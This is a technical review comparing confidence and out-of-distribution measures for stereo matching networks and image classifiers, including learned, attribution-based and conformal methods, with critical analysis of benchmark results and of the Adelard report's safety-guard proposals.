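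Poggi and colleagues conclude that learned confidence measures cope better than stereo networks with moving from synthetic to real images. They suggest this is because disparity maps look much the same in both, with smooth surfaces and sharp edges, whereas photographs differ from synthetic images in lighting and noise. With Census-CBCA, training on KITTI 2012 instead of synthetic images improved LAF's area on that dataset from 6.87 to 5.33. Random values would give 27.19, so training on synthetic images had already achieved most of the improvement over random.

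Moving from streets to the scenes in Middlebury and ETH3D hurt performance more, which Poggi and colleagues attribute to the different scene geometry. With GANet, MPN ranked 3rd on real images after synthetic training but last after training on the real street images of KITTI 2012. On ETH3D, the KITTI-trained version had an area of 12.67, worse than the 10.80 expected from random values. Training on real images therefore does not guarantee better performance on other real scenes.

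### Have learned measures settled the matter?

A network can learn to combine the cues that hand-crafted measures use, and it can outperform those measures on scenes like the ones it was trained on. After training on 20 pairs from KITTI 2012, LAF had a lower area on the rest of that dataset than any hand-crafted measure, with all five algorithms. With GANet, its area was 1.70, against 2.48 for the average peak ratio.

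Learned measures often lose their advantage on unfamiliar scenes. When all 23 were trained only on synthetic data, the average peak ratio beat every one of them on all four real datasets with GANet. After training on KITTI 2012, several learned measures beat the average peak ratio on the two KITTI datasets, but none did on Middlebury or ETH3D. The best learned area was 16.12 on Middlebury, against 12.82 for the average peak ratio, and 3.70 against 3.47 on ETH3D (lower is better). With MCCNN-SGM, the winner margin also beat every learned measure on Middlebury, whichever images they were trained on.

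The ranking of learned measures also changes with the algorithm. RCN, a network that uses only matching costs, ranked last among the learned measures on synthetic images with Census-CBCA and 22nd on real ones. With GANet, the same design trained on the same synthetic scenes ranked first on real images. Poggi and colleagues found that networks using only the disparity map could perform competitively on noisy maps like those from CBCA, but were much less useful on GANet's smooth ones. Choosing a network's input cues therefore still depends on the algorithm, much as choosing a formula does.

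### Newer networks, fog and rain

GANet was the only end-to-end stereo network in the 2021 comparison. Lee and colleagues later tested seven, including RAFT-Stereo. They compared five learned measures, trained on 20 KITTI 2012 pairs, with their own shift test, which slides one image sideways and checks whether the disparities change by the same amount. These are some of the areas, again multiplied by 100. The rain images come from Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic dataset.

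| Network and images | Shift test | LAF | LAF with shift test added | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo, KITTI 2012 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| RAFT-Stereo, Middlebury | 3.02 | 3.47 | 2.55 | 0.77 |
| PSMNet, rain | 2.50 | 1.85 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| IGEV-Stereo, rain | 1.84 | 2.60 | 1.16 | 0.38 |

LAF beats the shift test with RAFT-Stereo on KITTI 2012, where it was trained, and loses on Middlebury. In rain, the winner depends on the network. (The Middlebury figures are not comparable with those in the 2021 review, because Lee and colleagues counted only errors above 3 pixels there.)

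The more useful result is in the last two columns. Lee and colleagues tried seven networks on four main datasets, and in all 28 combinations a learned measure with the shift test as an extra input gave the lowest area. The shift test measures the stability of the whole network, while LAF looks for patterns in a single set of results, so each plausibly catches errors the other misses. With RAFT-Stereo on one graphics processor, LAF alone took 0.73 seconds per image, including the stereo matching, and LAF with the shift test took 1.70 seconds.

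Lee and colleagues also found that areas were generally higher in fog and rain than in the morning or at sunset, and attribute this to the absence of fog and rain from the training data. However, the area also depends on how many errors the stereo algorithm makes. With PSMNet, LAF's area rose from 0.81 at sunset to 1.85 in rain, but the best possible area also rose, from 0.20 to 0.71, because PSMNet made more errors. The higher area alone does not show that LAF became worse at finding those errors.

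The reference distances can be wrong as well. Min, Jeon and colleagues (2025) argue in *S2M2* that noise in KITTI's laser measurements makes its leaderboard unreliable. They inspected the data by hand and found consistent biases of up to 2 pixels. They have a stake in the argument, because their own network does worse on KITTI 2015 than networks adjusted to that dataset. But the problem would also affect tests of confidence. If the reference is 2 pixels too low and the prediction is 1.5 pixels too high, the recorded error is 3.5 pixels. The test then counts an acceptable disparity as wrong and penalises any measure that gave it high confidence.

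### What leads now

No confidence measure has been shown to be best for the newest stereo networks. Several of these networks are foundation models, which are large networks trained on varied data so that they work on new scenes without further training. Recent papers mostly test a new confidence measure on their own network, and they use different metrics.

Cai and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They built their measure and the measures they compared it with on the same base network, GwcNet. To reduce the effect of accuracy, they subtracted the best possible area from each measure's area and divided by the average error in pixels, so a perfect score is 0. On four datasets, their measure scored between 0.110 and 0.120. SEDNet, an earlier network trained to predict its own errors, scored between 0.134 and 0.169, and the variance of GwcNet's softmax output scored between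 0.188 and 0.283.

The adjustment removes most, but not all, of the effect of accuracy. If it were applied to right-or-wrong errors, random values would score 0.89 for an algorithm with a 20% error rate and 0.99 for one with a 2% error rate. Each method also changes how GwcNet is trained or read out, so the methods produced different disparities and each measure had a different set of errors to detect.

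Cai and colleagues also write that a model should report high uncertainty on out-of-distribution data even when it happens to make only a small error. Their own metric, sparsification, penalises this because it rewards high confidence wherever the error is small. An engineer who needs a warning of unfamiliar conditions therefore cannot choose a measure by sparsification results alone.

S2M2 computes its confidence by adding up its matching probabilities near the most likely disparity, then adjusts the total as it refines the disparity map. Min and colleagues report an average precision between 0.977 and 0.980 on synthetic SceneFlow images. Average precision is the share of accepted pixels that are right, averaged over the ranking. Its chance level depends on how common right answers are. In these tests, between 0.75% and 1.97% of disparities were off by more than 2 pixels. If all the other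 pixels counted as right, random confidence values would score at least 0.98. The reported average precision is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of a right answer and the chance level under that definition.

The generative network in *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* makes ten predictions, and their spread serves as a confidence measure. On 100 test scenes, keeping the most confident half of the pixels reduced the average error from 0.146 to 0.008 pixels. Choosing the half with the smallest true errors would have reduced it to 0.005. The spread was therefore close to ideal for that network at that threshold, but this result does not show how it compares with other measures.

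*Integrating Disparity Confidence Estimation into Relative Depth Prior-Guided Unsupervised Stereo Matching* measures confidence by comparing disparities with the output of Depth Anything V2, a foundation model that estimates relative depth from a single photograph. For each pixel, a neighbour scores 1 if the difference in disparity between the two is consistent with their difference in relative depth, and 0 otherwise. The confidence is the average score. The paper claims accuracy comparable to that of recent learned measures.

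This check is only partly independent. It avoids the matching problem because it uses a single photograph, but in this design the stereo network and Depth Anything V2 share an encoder, the part that turns the photograph into features. If the encoder misrepresents an unfamiliar object, both estimates could be wrong in the same way, and the votes would then support the wrong disparity. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats both the model and the check on its errors. An average over ordinary test images may not reveal it.

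The robot in *Uncertainty Aware Mapping for Vision-Based Underwater Robots* (2025) uses RAFT-Stereo. It measures confidence by the similarity between the features of matched pixels, and discards every pixel whose similarity is below a minimum. This is essentially the matching score computed on learned features. The matching score ranked anywhere from 1st to 30th in the 2021 comparison, so we can't tell from its record with other algorithms whether it suits RAFT-Stereo in murky water.

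## Learned, attribution-based and conformal confidence

The stereo measures need a cost curve or a disparity map, which most models don't have. The Adelard report describes three measures that apply to classifiers in general. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest learned confidence for an environmental guard, which watches for unfamiliar conditions, and attribution-based confidence for a health guard, which watches the model. They add that conformal prediction might detect individual out-of-distribution inputs. All three measures range from 0 to 1, but a value of 0.9 means something different in each.

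### Learned confidence

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor add a second output to an image classifier, a confidence score c between 0 and 1. The training data include the right label for each image but not the right value of c, so the network must learn c indirectly. DeVries and Taylor compare this to a test in which students can ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one. Students do best if they ask for hints only on questions they are likely to get wrong, so the number of hints indicates how confident they are.

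During training, the algorithm mixes the network's predicted probabilities, p, with the correct answer, y:

p′ = cp + (1 − c)y

It then adjusts the network to reduce

−ln(p′ for the true class) − k ln c

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the true class a low probability. The second term, weighted by k, penalizes the use of hints. When c is 1, the network receives no hints and the second term is zero. As c approaches 0, the mixture approaches the correct answer, but the second term grows without limit.

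The best c for a training image follows from a little calculus. If p is now the probability that the network gives to the true class, the mixed probability is 1 − c(1 − p). Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

(1 − p) / (1 − c(1 − p)) = k / c

and therefore

c = k / ((1 − p)(1 + k))

If the formula gives more than 1, the best c is 1.

| Probability of the true class | Best c, k = 0.1 | Best c, k = 0.5 |
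|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The same prediction gets a c of 0.23 or 0.83 depending on the hint penalty k, so c is not the probability that the prediction is right. The penalty can also affect how well c ranks predictions, because the best c reaches 1 when p reaches 1/(1 + k), and all predictions with a higher p tie. This threshold is 0.91 for k = 0.1 and 0.67 for k = 0.5.

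In the formula, the true class is known, but the network has to produce c from the image alone. Suppose 60% of the images that look a certain way belong to one class and 40% to another, and the network predicts exactly those probabilities. The c that minimises the average loss is then 0.19 for k = 0.1 and 0.68 for k = 0.5, so it still depends heavily on k.

In DeVries and Taylor's early attempts, c often drifted to 1 for every image, so they set a budget for the average of −ln c and adjust k after each training step to move the average towards it. Their budget of 0.3 corresponds to a typical c (the geometric mean) of 0.74, whether the network is right on 80% of its training images or 99%. They chose the budget so that the best threshold for detecting unfamiliar images would be around 0.5, which they considered intuitive for users, but a user could easily mistake that 0.5 for an even chance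 of being wrong.

The budget has side effects. On a simple artificial dataset with two classes, adding noise raised the lowest confidence values, presumably because the same budget had to cover more difficult points. Conversely, when a network had memorised its training set and no longer made errors, it began to assign low confidence to images that it should have classified easily. DeVries and Taylor cropped, flipped and partly masked the training images so that the network would keep making some mistakes. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a fixed amount of uncertainty may be hard to justify, since some datasets are very clear and others are mostly noise.

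For the main tests, DeVries and Taylor trained networks on either small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or photographs of house numbers. They then showed the networks photographs from other collections. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each measure accepted with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Network | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, learned | House numbers, softmax | House numbers, learned |
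|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 40.9% | 28.9% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| WideResNet | 36.1% | 23.3% | 15.7% | 5.3% |
| VGG13 | 41.6% | 19.2% | 14.2% | 4.3% |

Learned confidence did better than the maximum softmax probability in all six comparisons, and adding it hardly changed the networks' accuracy. But with CIFAR-10 it still accepted between 19% and 29% of the unfamiliar images, which is a high rate for a method meant to reject them.

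ODIN, an earlier method, slightly alters each image to raise the network's confidence, because the alteration tends to raise it more for familiar images. With a similar alteration added, learned confidence beat ODIN in five of six comparisons. The exception was DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where learned confidence accepted 16.2% of unfamiliar images and ODIN accepted 7.8%. DeVries and Taylor chose the size of the alteration using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, so these results depend on engineers already having samples of what they want to detect.

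Engineers often have no unfamiliar images with which to set the threshold, so DeVries and Taylor also tried setting it with the network's mistakes on familiar images. They measured the average of two error rates, the share of familiar images rejected and the share of unfamiliar images accepted. The change raised this average from 9.1% to 10.8% for VGG13 on CIFAR-10, and from 10.9% to 12.7% for DenseNet. The DenseNet result was worse than the 11.8% that the softmax achieved under the same procedure. The new threshold was always higher than the best one for detecting unfamiliar images, so it at least erred towards rejecting too many images.

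These tests score c as a detector of novelty, but the network learns c from errors on familiar images, and nothing in the loss makes c low for unfamiliar ones. The network also computes c from the same layer of features as the class probabilities. If an unfamiliar animal produces the features of a cat, the network may call it a cat and give it a high c, which would be a common-cause failure. (An ensemble of separately trained networks offers more variety because its members need not share the same features.) Bloomfield and colleagues therefore consider learned confidence unlikely to be enough on its own.

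### Attribution-based confidence

Attribution-based confidence measures how easily a prediction changes when parts of the input change. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) compute it in four steps in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*.

1. Calculate each pixel's attribution, its contribution to the score of the predicted class. One method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline such as an all-black picture and gradually turns it into the real one. It adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way.
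2. Divide each attribution by the pixel's value, drop any minus sign, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Make altered copies of the picture by resetting pixels to the baseline with these probabilities.
4. Report the share of copies for which the network's prediction stays the same.

(The Adelard report leaves the division in the second step out of its main text but includes it in the appendix.) The weighting saves time because a picture has thousands of pixels, and changing most of them has no effect on the prediction. Finding a weak point through random changes would therefore require a huge number of copies.

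An invented model with three inputs shows how this works. Each input is 1 and its baseline is 0. The predicted class scores 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 5, and its only rival always scores 2.5. Each copy resets one input to its baseline. The attributions are 3, 1 and 1, so the inputs are reset with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Resetting x₁ lowers the score to 2 and flips the prediction, but resetting x₂ or x₃ lowers it only to 4, so the prediction stays the same. The confidence is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. With equal probabilities it would be 0.67, which illustrates why Jha and colleagues call their measure conservative.

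The printed algorithm is unclear about how many pixels to reset. Because the probabilities add up to 1, drawing each pixel independently would reset one per copy on average. However, an illustration in the same paper masks the pixels with the top 0.2% and 4% of attributions. In it, a photograph of a sailing boat keeps its label after the masking. When a sticker is added to the photograph, the network labels it a banana, but labels many of the masked copies a boat again.

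Jha and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits on two other datasets. They report that 70% of the digits received confidence above 0.85, compared with 26% of printed letters and 19% of clothing images. Rejecting every input below that threshold would therefore exclude 30% of the digits and still accept about a quarter of the letters. When they rotated digits by up to 50 degrees, confidence fell along with accuracy. Most photographs with stickers designed to cause misclassification also received low confidence. The results varied with the attribution method, and DeepSHAP separated familiar from unfamiliar images slightly better than Integrated Gradients.

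*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha et al., 2019) appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. One reviewer asked for an AUROC for identifying wrong predictions. The published results mostly show how the scores are distributed, which makes the measure hard to compare with others. The same reviewer was not convinced that it does better than Platt scaling, which uses held-out data to correct a network's stated probabilities. Another reviewer warned that an attacker who knew about the attributions could fool the measure as well as the network. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that attributions can be attacked but argue that it is harder to fool the network and the measure together.

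The first reviewer also questioned the all-black baseline, because black pixels can never receive attribution. The handwritten digits are white on black, so the altered copies can lose strokes but never gain them. A 3 therefore cannot turn into an 8, even if it is only one short stroke away, though an 8 might turn into a 3.

A novel input can receive high confidence if it is far from any point where the prediction would change. Suppose no training input to the three-input model exceeded 2, and it now receives an input where all three values are 10. The predicted class scores 50. Resetting any one value leaves that score at 20 or more, well above the rival class's 2.5, so the confidence is 1. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this limit and say that the measure would probably need a separate environmental guard. They also doubt that it would work as well when the model gives a novel input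 the same class as the baseline. In that case, every change moves the input towards the baseline, which the model already puts in the predicted class.

### Comparing attribution scores between models

Bloomfield and colleagues wrongly argue that attribution-based confidence treats the model as a black box, so its values correspond to probabilities and are comparable between models. They also wrongly claim that it needs no new testing or calibration after retraining. These properties would be very useful in an assurance case.

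Attribution-based confidence estimates the probability that an altered copy of an input keeps its label, not the probability that the label is right. If someone adds a huge constant to one class's score in a ten-class network, the network assigns that class to every picture, including the altered copies, so its confidence is always 1, the maximum. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, it is right 10% of the time, the same as random guessing.

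The value also depends on choices unrelated to the model. If the baseline in the three-input example were 0.5 instead of 0, the attributions would halve and the probabilities would stay the same. But resetting x₁ would leave a score of 3.5, still above the rival's, so the confidence would rise from 0.4 to 1. To compare two models, engineers would at least have to use the same baseline, attribution method and number of altered pixels, and they would still be comparing the models' stability rather than their accuracy.

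The version that Jha and colleagues tested also does not treat the model as a black box. It uses Integrated Gradients, which needs the network's gradients. These describe how the network's score responds to tiny changes in each pixel, and engineers normally compute them from the network's internals. Jha and colleagues claim only that the measure requires no training data or separate calibration data. That makes it easier to compute for a retrained model, but engineers would still have to check how often the new model is wrong at each confidence score.

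### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the user first chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method returns a set of labels large enough to meet it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this reverses the usual order, in which a model makes a prediction and a measure then estimates its uncertainty.

Conformal prediction needs a nonconformity measure, a rule for scoring how unusual a labelled example looks beside the others. To classify a new input, the procedure in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) tries each possible label in turn. It adds the input with that label to the earlier examples and scores them all. The label's p-value is the share of examples, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one. A p-value of 0.02 means the new example, with that label, is among the most unusual 2%. For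 an error rate ε, the prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above ε.

This works if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same examples is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. The new example, with its true label, is then no more likely than any other to be among the strangest, so its p-value is ε or less with probability at most ε. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever nonconformity measure the user picks, though a poor choice makes the sets larger.

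Shafer and Vovk apply conformal prediction to 19 numbers, ranging from 10 to 22, that Emanuel Czuber's students obtained in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn. The 20th number had at most a 1 in 20 chance of being further from the overall average than all the others. They therefore predict with 95% confidence that it is a whole number from 10 to 23, and it was 16. A standard formula that also assumes a normal distribution gives the same range.

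The 95% confidence level of a conformal predictor describes the method before anyone sees the data. Shafer and Vovk compare it to an offer to bet at 19 to 1, which a person might want to withdraw after seeing the prediction set. An empty set is certainly wrong, and a set containing every possible label is certainly right.

Exchangeability is hard to guarantee in a working system. A car's camera usually takes foggy pictures one after another, so their order matters. Bloomfield and colleagues describe another problem. If the system adds new inputs to its stored examples, several similar out-of-distribution inputs would conform to each other, and later ones would no longer look strange.

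### Confidence and credibility

A system that needs a single answer can pick the label with the largest p-value. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, describe that answer with two numbers. Confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value, so it is high when every other label looks unlikely. Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is low when even the best label fits badly.

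| P-values for three labels | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The second input fits none of the labels, yet it has the higher confidence. A guard that checked only confidence would rank it above the first. Gammerman and Vovk give a real example from a set of handwritten digits, where their method mistook a 6 for a 4 with 98.93% confidence but only 1.43% credibility. They say that a picture of a letter would also have very low credibility.

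The Adelard report defines credibility with the second most likely label instead of the most likely one. This makes credibility equal to 1 minus confidence, apart from the effect of ties. The two inputs in the table would then have credibilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the large difference between them would disappear. The report also says a guard would probably need a minimum for both numbers, but under its definition, a guard that required a confidence of 0.95 and a credibility of 0.10 would reject almost every input. The surrounding text correctly describes how the usual definition behaves, so this is probably a slip, but an engineer could easily copy the wrong definition into code.

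With the usual definitions, a threshold on credibility limits the rate of false alarms, which a threshold on either of the other two measures does not. Credibility is at least as large as the true label's p-value, so if the examples are exchangeable, at most 5% of familiar inputs will have a credibility of 0.05 or less. An engineer knows this limit before running any tests. No similar limit applies to how many novel inputs the guard will miss.

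Predictions with a conformal confidence of 0.99 or more can be wrong more than 1% of the time. When such a prediction is wrong, the true label's p-value is at most 0.01, which happens for at most 1% of all inputs. But if only 2% of inputs reach that confidence, half of their predictions could be wrong.

### One flower, three credibilities

Credibility also depends on the nonconformity measure. Shafer and Vovk took a random sample of 25 irises and predicted the species of the last one from the length of its sepals, the leaf-like parts under the petals. Its sepal length, 6.8, was the greatest in the sample. They used three nonconformity measures and correctly predicted *versicolor* with each. They then repeated the procedure on 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers, with an allowed error rate of 8%.

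| Nonconformity measure | Confidence, first flower | Credibility, first flower | Sets with the right species | Sets with one species | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 92% | 32% | 959 | 196 | 84% |
| Distance from species average | 96% | 8% | 918 | 474 | 93% |
| Support-vector machine | 92% | 100% | 957 | 237 | 82% |

The support-vector machine separates the two species with a band of sepal lengths from 5.5 to 5.7, and it scores a flower as strange only if it is inside the band or on the wrong side. A sepal of 6.8 is on the right side for *versicolor*, so it gets a credibility of 100%. A sepal ten times as long would also get 100%, but measuring strangeness by distance from the species average would give that flower 4%, the lowest value possible with 25 examples. Both results are called credibility, although the first reflects position relative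 to a boundary and the second reflects novelty.

The last column matters most for a system that acts on a single answer. Two of the three measures met the 92% target overall, and the third fell short by a small amount consistent with chance. But most of the nearest-neighbour measure's sets contained both species and so could not be wrong. Of its 196 single answers, 32 were wrong (16%, twice the allowed 8%). These samples are tiny, and a larger one would produce fewer uncertain sets, but the guarantee never applies to the single answers alone.

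### A conformal monitor for traffic signs

The full procedure scores every example again for each possible label, which is slow for a large dataset. A faster version, inductive conformal prediction, sets aside some examples for calibration and scores them once in advance. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) used this version in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* to monitor two networks, one that recognised German traffic signs and one that classified data from a robot navigation dataset.

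The monitor compares features from the layer just before the network's output, because comparing raw images pixel by pixel would be too slow. One nonconformity measure divides the distance to the nearest training example with the candidate label by the distance to the nearest one with any other label. Another uses the distance to the average features of each class, which saves memory because the monitor stores only one point per class.

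The monitor accepts a prediction if the set contains one label and raises an alarm if it contains several. It has a separate output for an empty set, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos suggest may indicate an out-of-distribution input. They report few alarms and well-calibrated error rates on both datasets. They treat a single label as a confident prediction with error rate ε. As in the iris example, the error rate among single-label predictions can be higher than ε, but the difference is small when almost all sets contain one label. If 95% of sets contain one label and ε is 1%, at most about 1.05% of the single-label predictions are wrong.

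Boursinos and Koutsoukos either set ε very low to meet safety requirements or choose the value that minimises the number of sets with several labels. A very low ε can cause problems with novel inputs. The table applies their rule to the two inputs from the earlier example, where the second input fits none of the labels.

| Allowed error rate ε | P-values 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 | P-values 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 |
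|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | Two labels, alarm | One label, accepted |
| 0.05 | One label, accepted | Empty set |

At the stricter setting, the monitor raises an alarm for the ordinary input and accepts the strange one. A separate minimum credibility of 0.05 would reject the strange input at either setting. It would not reject the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment if they were as close to the cats in feature space as a typical cat is, because their credibility would also be high.

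## Image classifiers: detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar images

An image classifier computes features from a photograph, combines them into one logit per class, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax. Each stage can discard information about the photograph that later stages cannot recover. The main confidence scores use the outputs of different stages, which explains much of the difference in what they can detect.

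### Scores from the output

The maximum softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same value, 0.987, as logits of 4, −1 and −1. The maximum logit, a score that skips the softmax, is 10 in the first case and 4 in the second. Supporters of the maximum logit argue that the softmax cancels out the strength of the features, which tends to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images.

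Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that the maximum softmax probability also loses information because it is a single number. From any point in feature space, it changes fastest in only one direction, and a small step at right angles to that direction hardly changes it. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), has 768 features, so small steps in 767 independent directions leave its confidence almost the same, even if they make the image less typical of its class.

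### Disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design but different random starting points. Its confidence is usually the largest class probability after averaging the networks' outputs. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with one network by running the same image through it many times, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and averaging the results.

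Averaging the probabilities from several networks can hide disagreement between them. Suppose two networks both give a picture a probability of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". For a second picture, one network gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives "dog" 0.99. Both pictures have an average of 0.5 for each class. To distinguish them, researchers use entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. They calculate the entropy of the average probabilities and subtract the average of the networks' individual entropies. The result is 0 for the first picture, where the networks agree, and 0.64 for the second, close to the maximum of 0.69.

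In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) used dropout on convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer, and found that disagreement usually did slightly worse on unknown classes than the average entropy, which ignores disagreement. In theory, disagreement should be especially good at detecting novelty, because it should indicate a gap in what the networks have learned. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared many uncertainty estimates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and concluded that methods for separating the types of uncertainty do not yet do so in practice, and that different estimates work best for different tasks.

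### Distance to training images

The Mahalanobis distance compares an image's features, f, with the average features of a class, μ. It allows for how much the features normally vary within classes, recorded in a covariance matrix, Σ:

√((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The score is the distance to the nearest class. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, so a difference of 2 counts as 1 when the standard deviation is 2 and as 4 when it is 0.5.

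This method usually assumes that the features of every class form a cloud of the same shape, with values that follow a bell curve. That assumption suits some networks better than others. Shin and Kim removed the main directions of variation from the features and examined what remained. Within classes, the remainder was close to a bell curve in ViT-B/16, but extreme values were much more common in the convolutional networks.

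A nearest-neighbour score avoids the assumption by measuring the distance to the k-th closest training image in feature space. But the system has to store the features of the training images and search them for every prediction.

### Feature collapse

Suppose a network computes only one feature, x₁ + x₂, and all its training images have values of (x₁, x₂) near (1, 1). An image with values (5, −3) is unlike any of them, but its feature is also 2. Distances in feature space, logits and softmax outputs can't be used to identify the image as unfamiliar, because they all depend only on that feature.

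Feature collapse occurs when a classifier gives an unfamiliar image the same features as familiar images. The experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues came close to this, because the dogs' features overlapped heavily but not completely with the cats' features.

A feature distance can therefore detect some unfamiliar images that the softmax misses, but it cannot detect differences that the features don't preserve. The members of an ensemble may lose different information, but they may also all lose the same information because they are trained on the same images and classes.

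Features from earlier in the network retain more information about the image, but using them does not reliably improve detection of unfamiliar images. One version of the Mahalanobis score combines distances from several layers. On one test with 100 familiar classes and similar-looking unfamiliar images, it had an AUROC of 0.463, worse than chance, while the version using only the last layer had 0.587.

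### Ranking the novelty detectors

Those figures come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, who compared about 40 methods for detecting images of unknown classes. They used four sets of familiar images, including CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet-1K (a thousand). They paired each set with "near" unfamiliar images, which are harder to detect, and "far" ones, such as photographs of textures. They removed pictures of familiar classes from the unfamiliar sets, including 1,203 from one collection alone. They tuned the methods on unfamiliar classes that were not in the final test, which makes the results more realistic than DeVries and Taylor's.

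The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. The ranks are among the methods that need no change to the classifier's training, of which there are 20 for CIFAR-10 and 19 for ImageNet-1K. ASH alters the features before computing the logits.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 (5th) | 0.760 (7th) | 0.852 (15th) |
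| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 (10th) | 0.554 (17th) | 0.743 (17th) |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 (1st) | 0.711 (15th) | 0.902 (7th) |
| ASH | 0.753 (16th) | 0.782 (1st) | 0.957 (1st) |

The nearest-neighbour score and ASH almost swap ranks between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. Both the networks and the images differ, so the table doesn't show which difference is responsible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere.

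On ImageNet-1K, near images are harder for detectors than far ones partly because of how they were chosen. With a thousand classes, it was hard to say which unfamiliar images were similar in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections into near and far by how well detectors did on them.

Learned confidence, which a network develops during training by receiving hints in exchange for a penalty, also performs differently across datasets. On near images, it scored higher than the maximum softmax probability with CIFAR-10 (0.898 against 0.880) but lower with CIFAR-100 (0.716 against 0.803) and ImageNet-1K (0.707 against 0.760).

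Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, in which a blurred dog counts as familiar because "dog" is a known class, so a detector loses marks for flagging it. All the methods did much worse on this test. It suits a system that should keep working through blur, but an environmental guard may need to flag blur, so a good full-spectrum result could mislead an engineer choosing one.

### One test for both tasks

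Jaeger and colleagues object that many novelty detectors are meant to prevent wrong predictions, yet researchers test them on something else. They ran the same tests on methods for detecting errors and methods for detecting unfamiliar images. Their six datasets included wildlife photographs, tissue images and house numbers. Some tests used familiar images, while others used corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, or classes the network had never seen.

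They scored each method by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Like the area used for stereo, it averages the error rate among accepted predictions, so lower is better. In the tests with unknown classes, they left out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, so the unfamiliar images were the only failures to detect.

These are results for a vision transformer, multiplied by 1,000. As with the stereo areas, they are comparable only within a row.

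| Familiar images | Test images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Familiar digits | 4.02 | 4.91 | 5.21 |
| House numbers | Digits left out of training | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar objects | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
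| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 238 | 226 | 219 |

Of nine scores tested on house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance was the worst at finding errors on familiar digits but the best at finding digits the network had never seen. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers, however, the maximum softmax probability did better than the Mahalanobis distance (456 against 470).

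The row for new varieties is the most worrying for a safety argument. The classifier must recognise a known class from a variety missing from its training data, much as a car might encounter an unfamiliar model of truck. The images are new in a sense, and the classifier makes more mistakes on them, but the distance score is more than twice as bad as the softmax at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

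Across the whole range of tests, no published method beat the softmax baseline, either from a single run or averaged over dropout runs. But averaging made the transformer worse on tissue images that differed from the training data, raising its area from 62.5 to 304.

Learned confidence again did best on CIFAR-10. With a convolutional network and familiar images, its area was 5.22, against 5.62 for the maximum softmax probability (lower is better). It did worse than the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-100 (91.3 against 70.2), wildlife photographs (95.8 against 62.3) and house numbers (7.27 against 4.85), even though DeVries and Taylor had used house numbers in their tests.

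The AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, which matters when a confidence method changes the classifier. When Jaeger and colleagues measured ranking alone, ConfidNet, a network trained to predict the probability of the true class, ranked errors better than averaged dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the system accepted fewer errors overall. Its AURC on CIFAR-100 was 67.0, compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet. The AURC is useful for choosing a complete system, but it can't show whether a low score came from better confidence estimates or a more accurate classifier.

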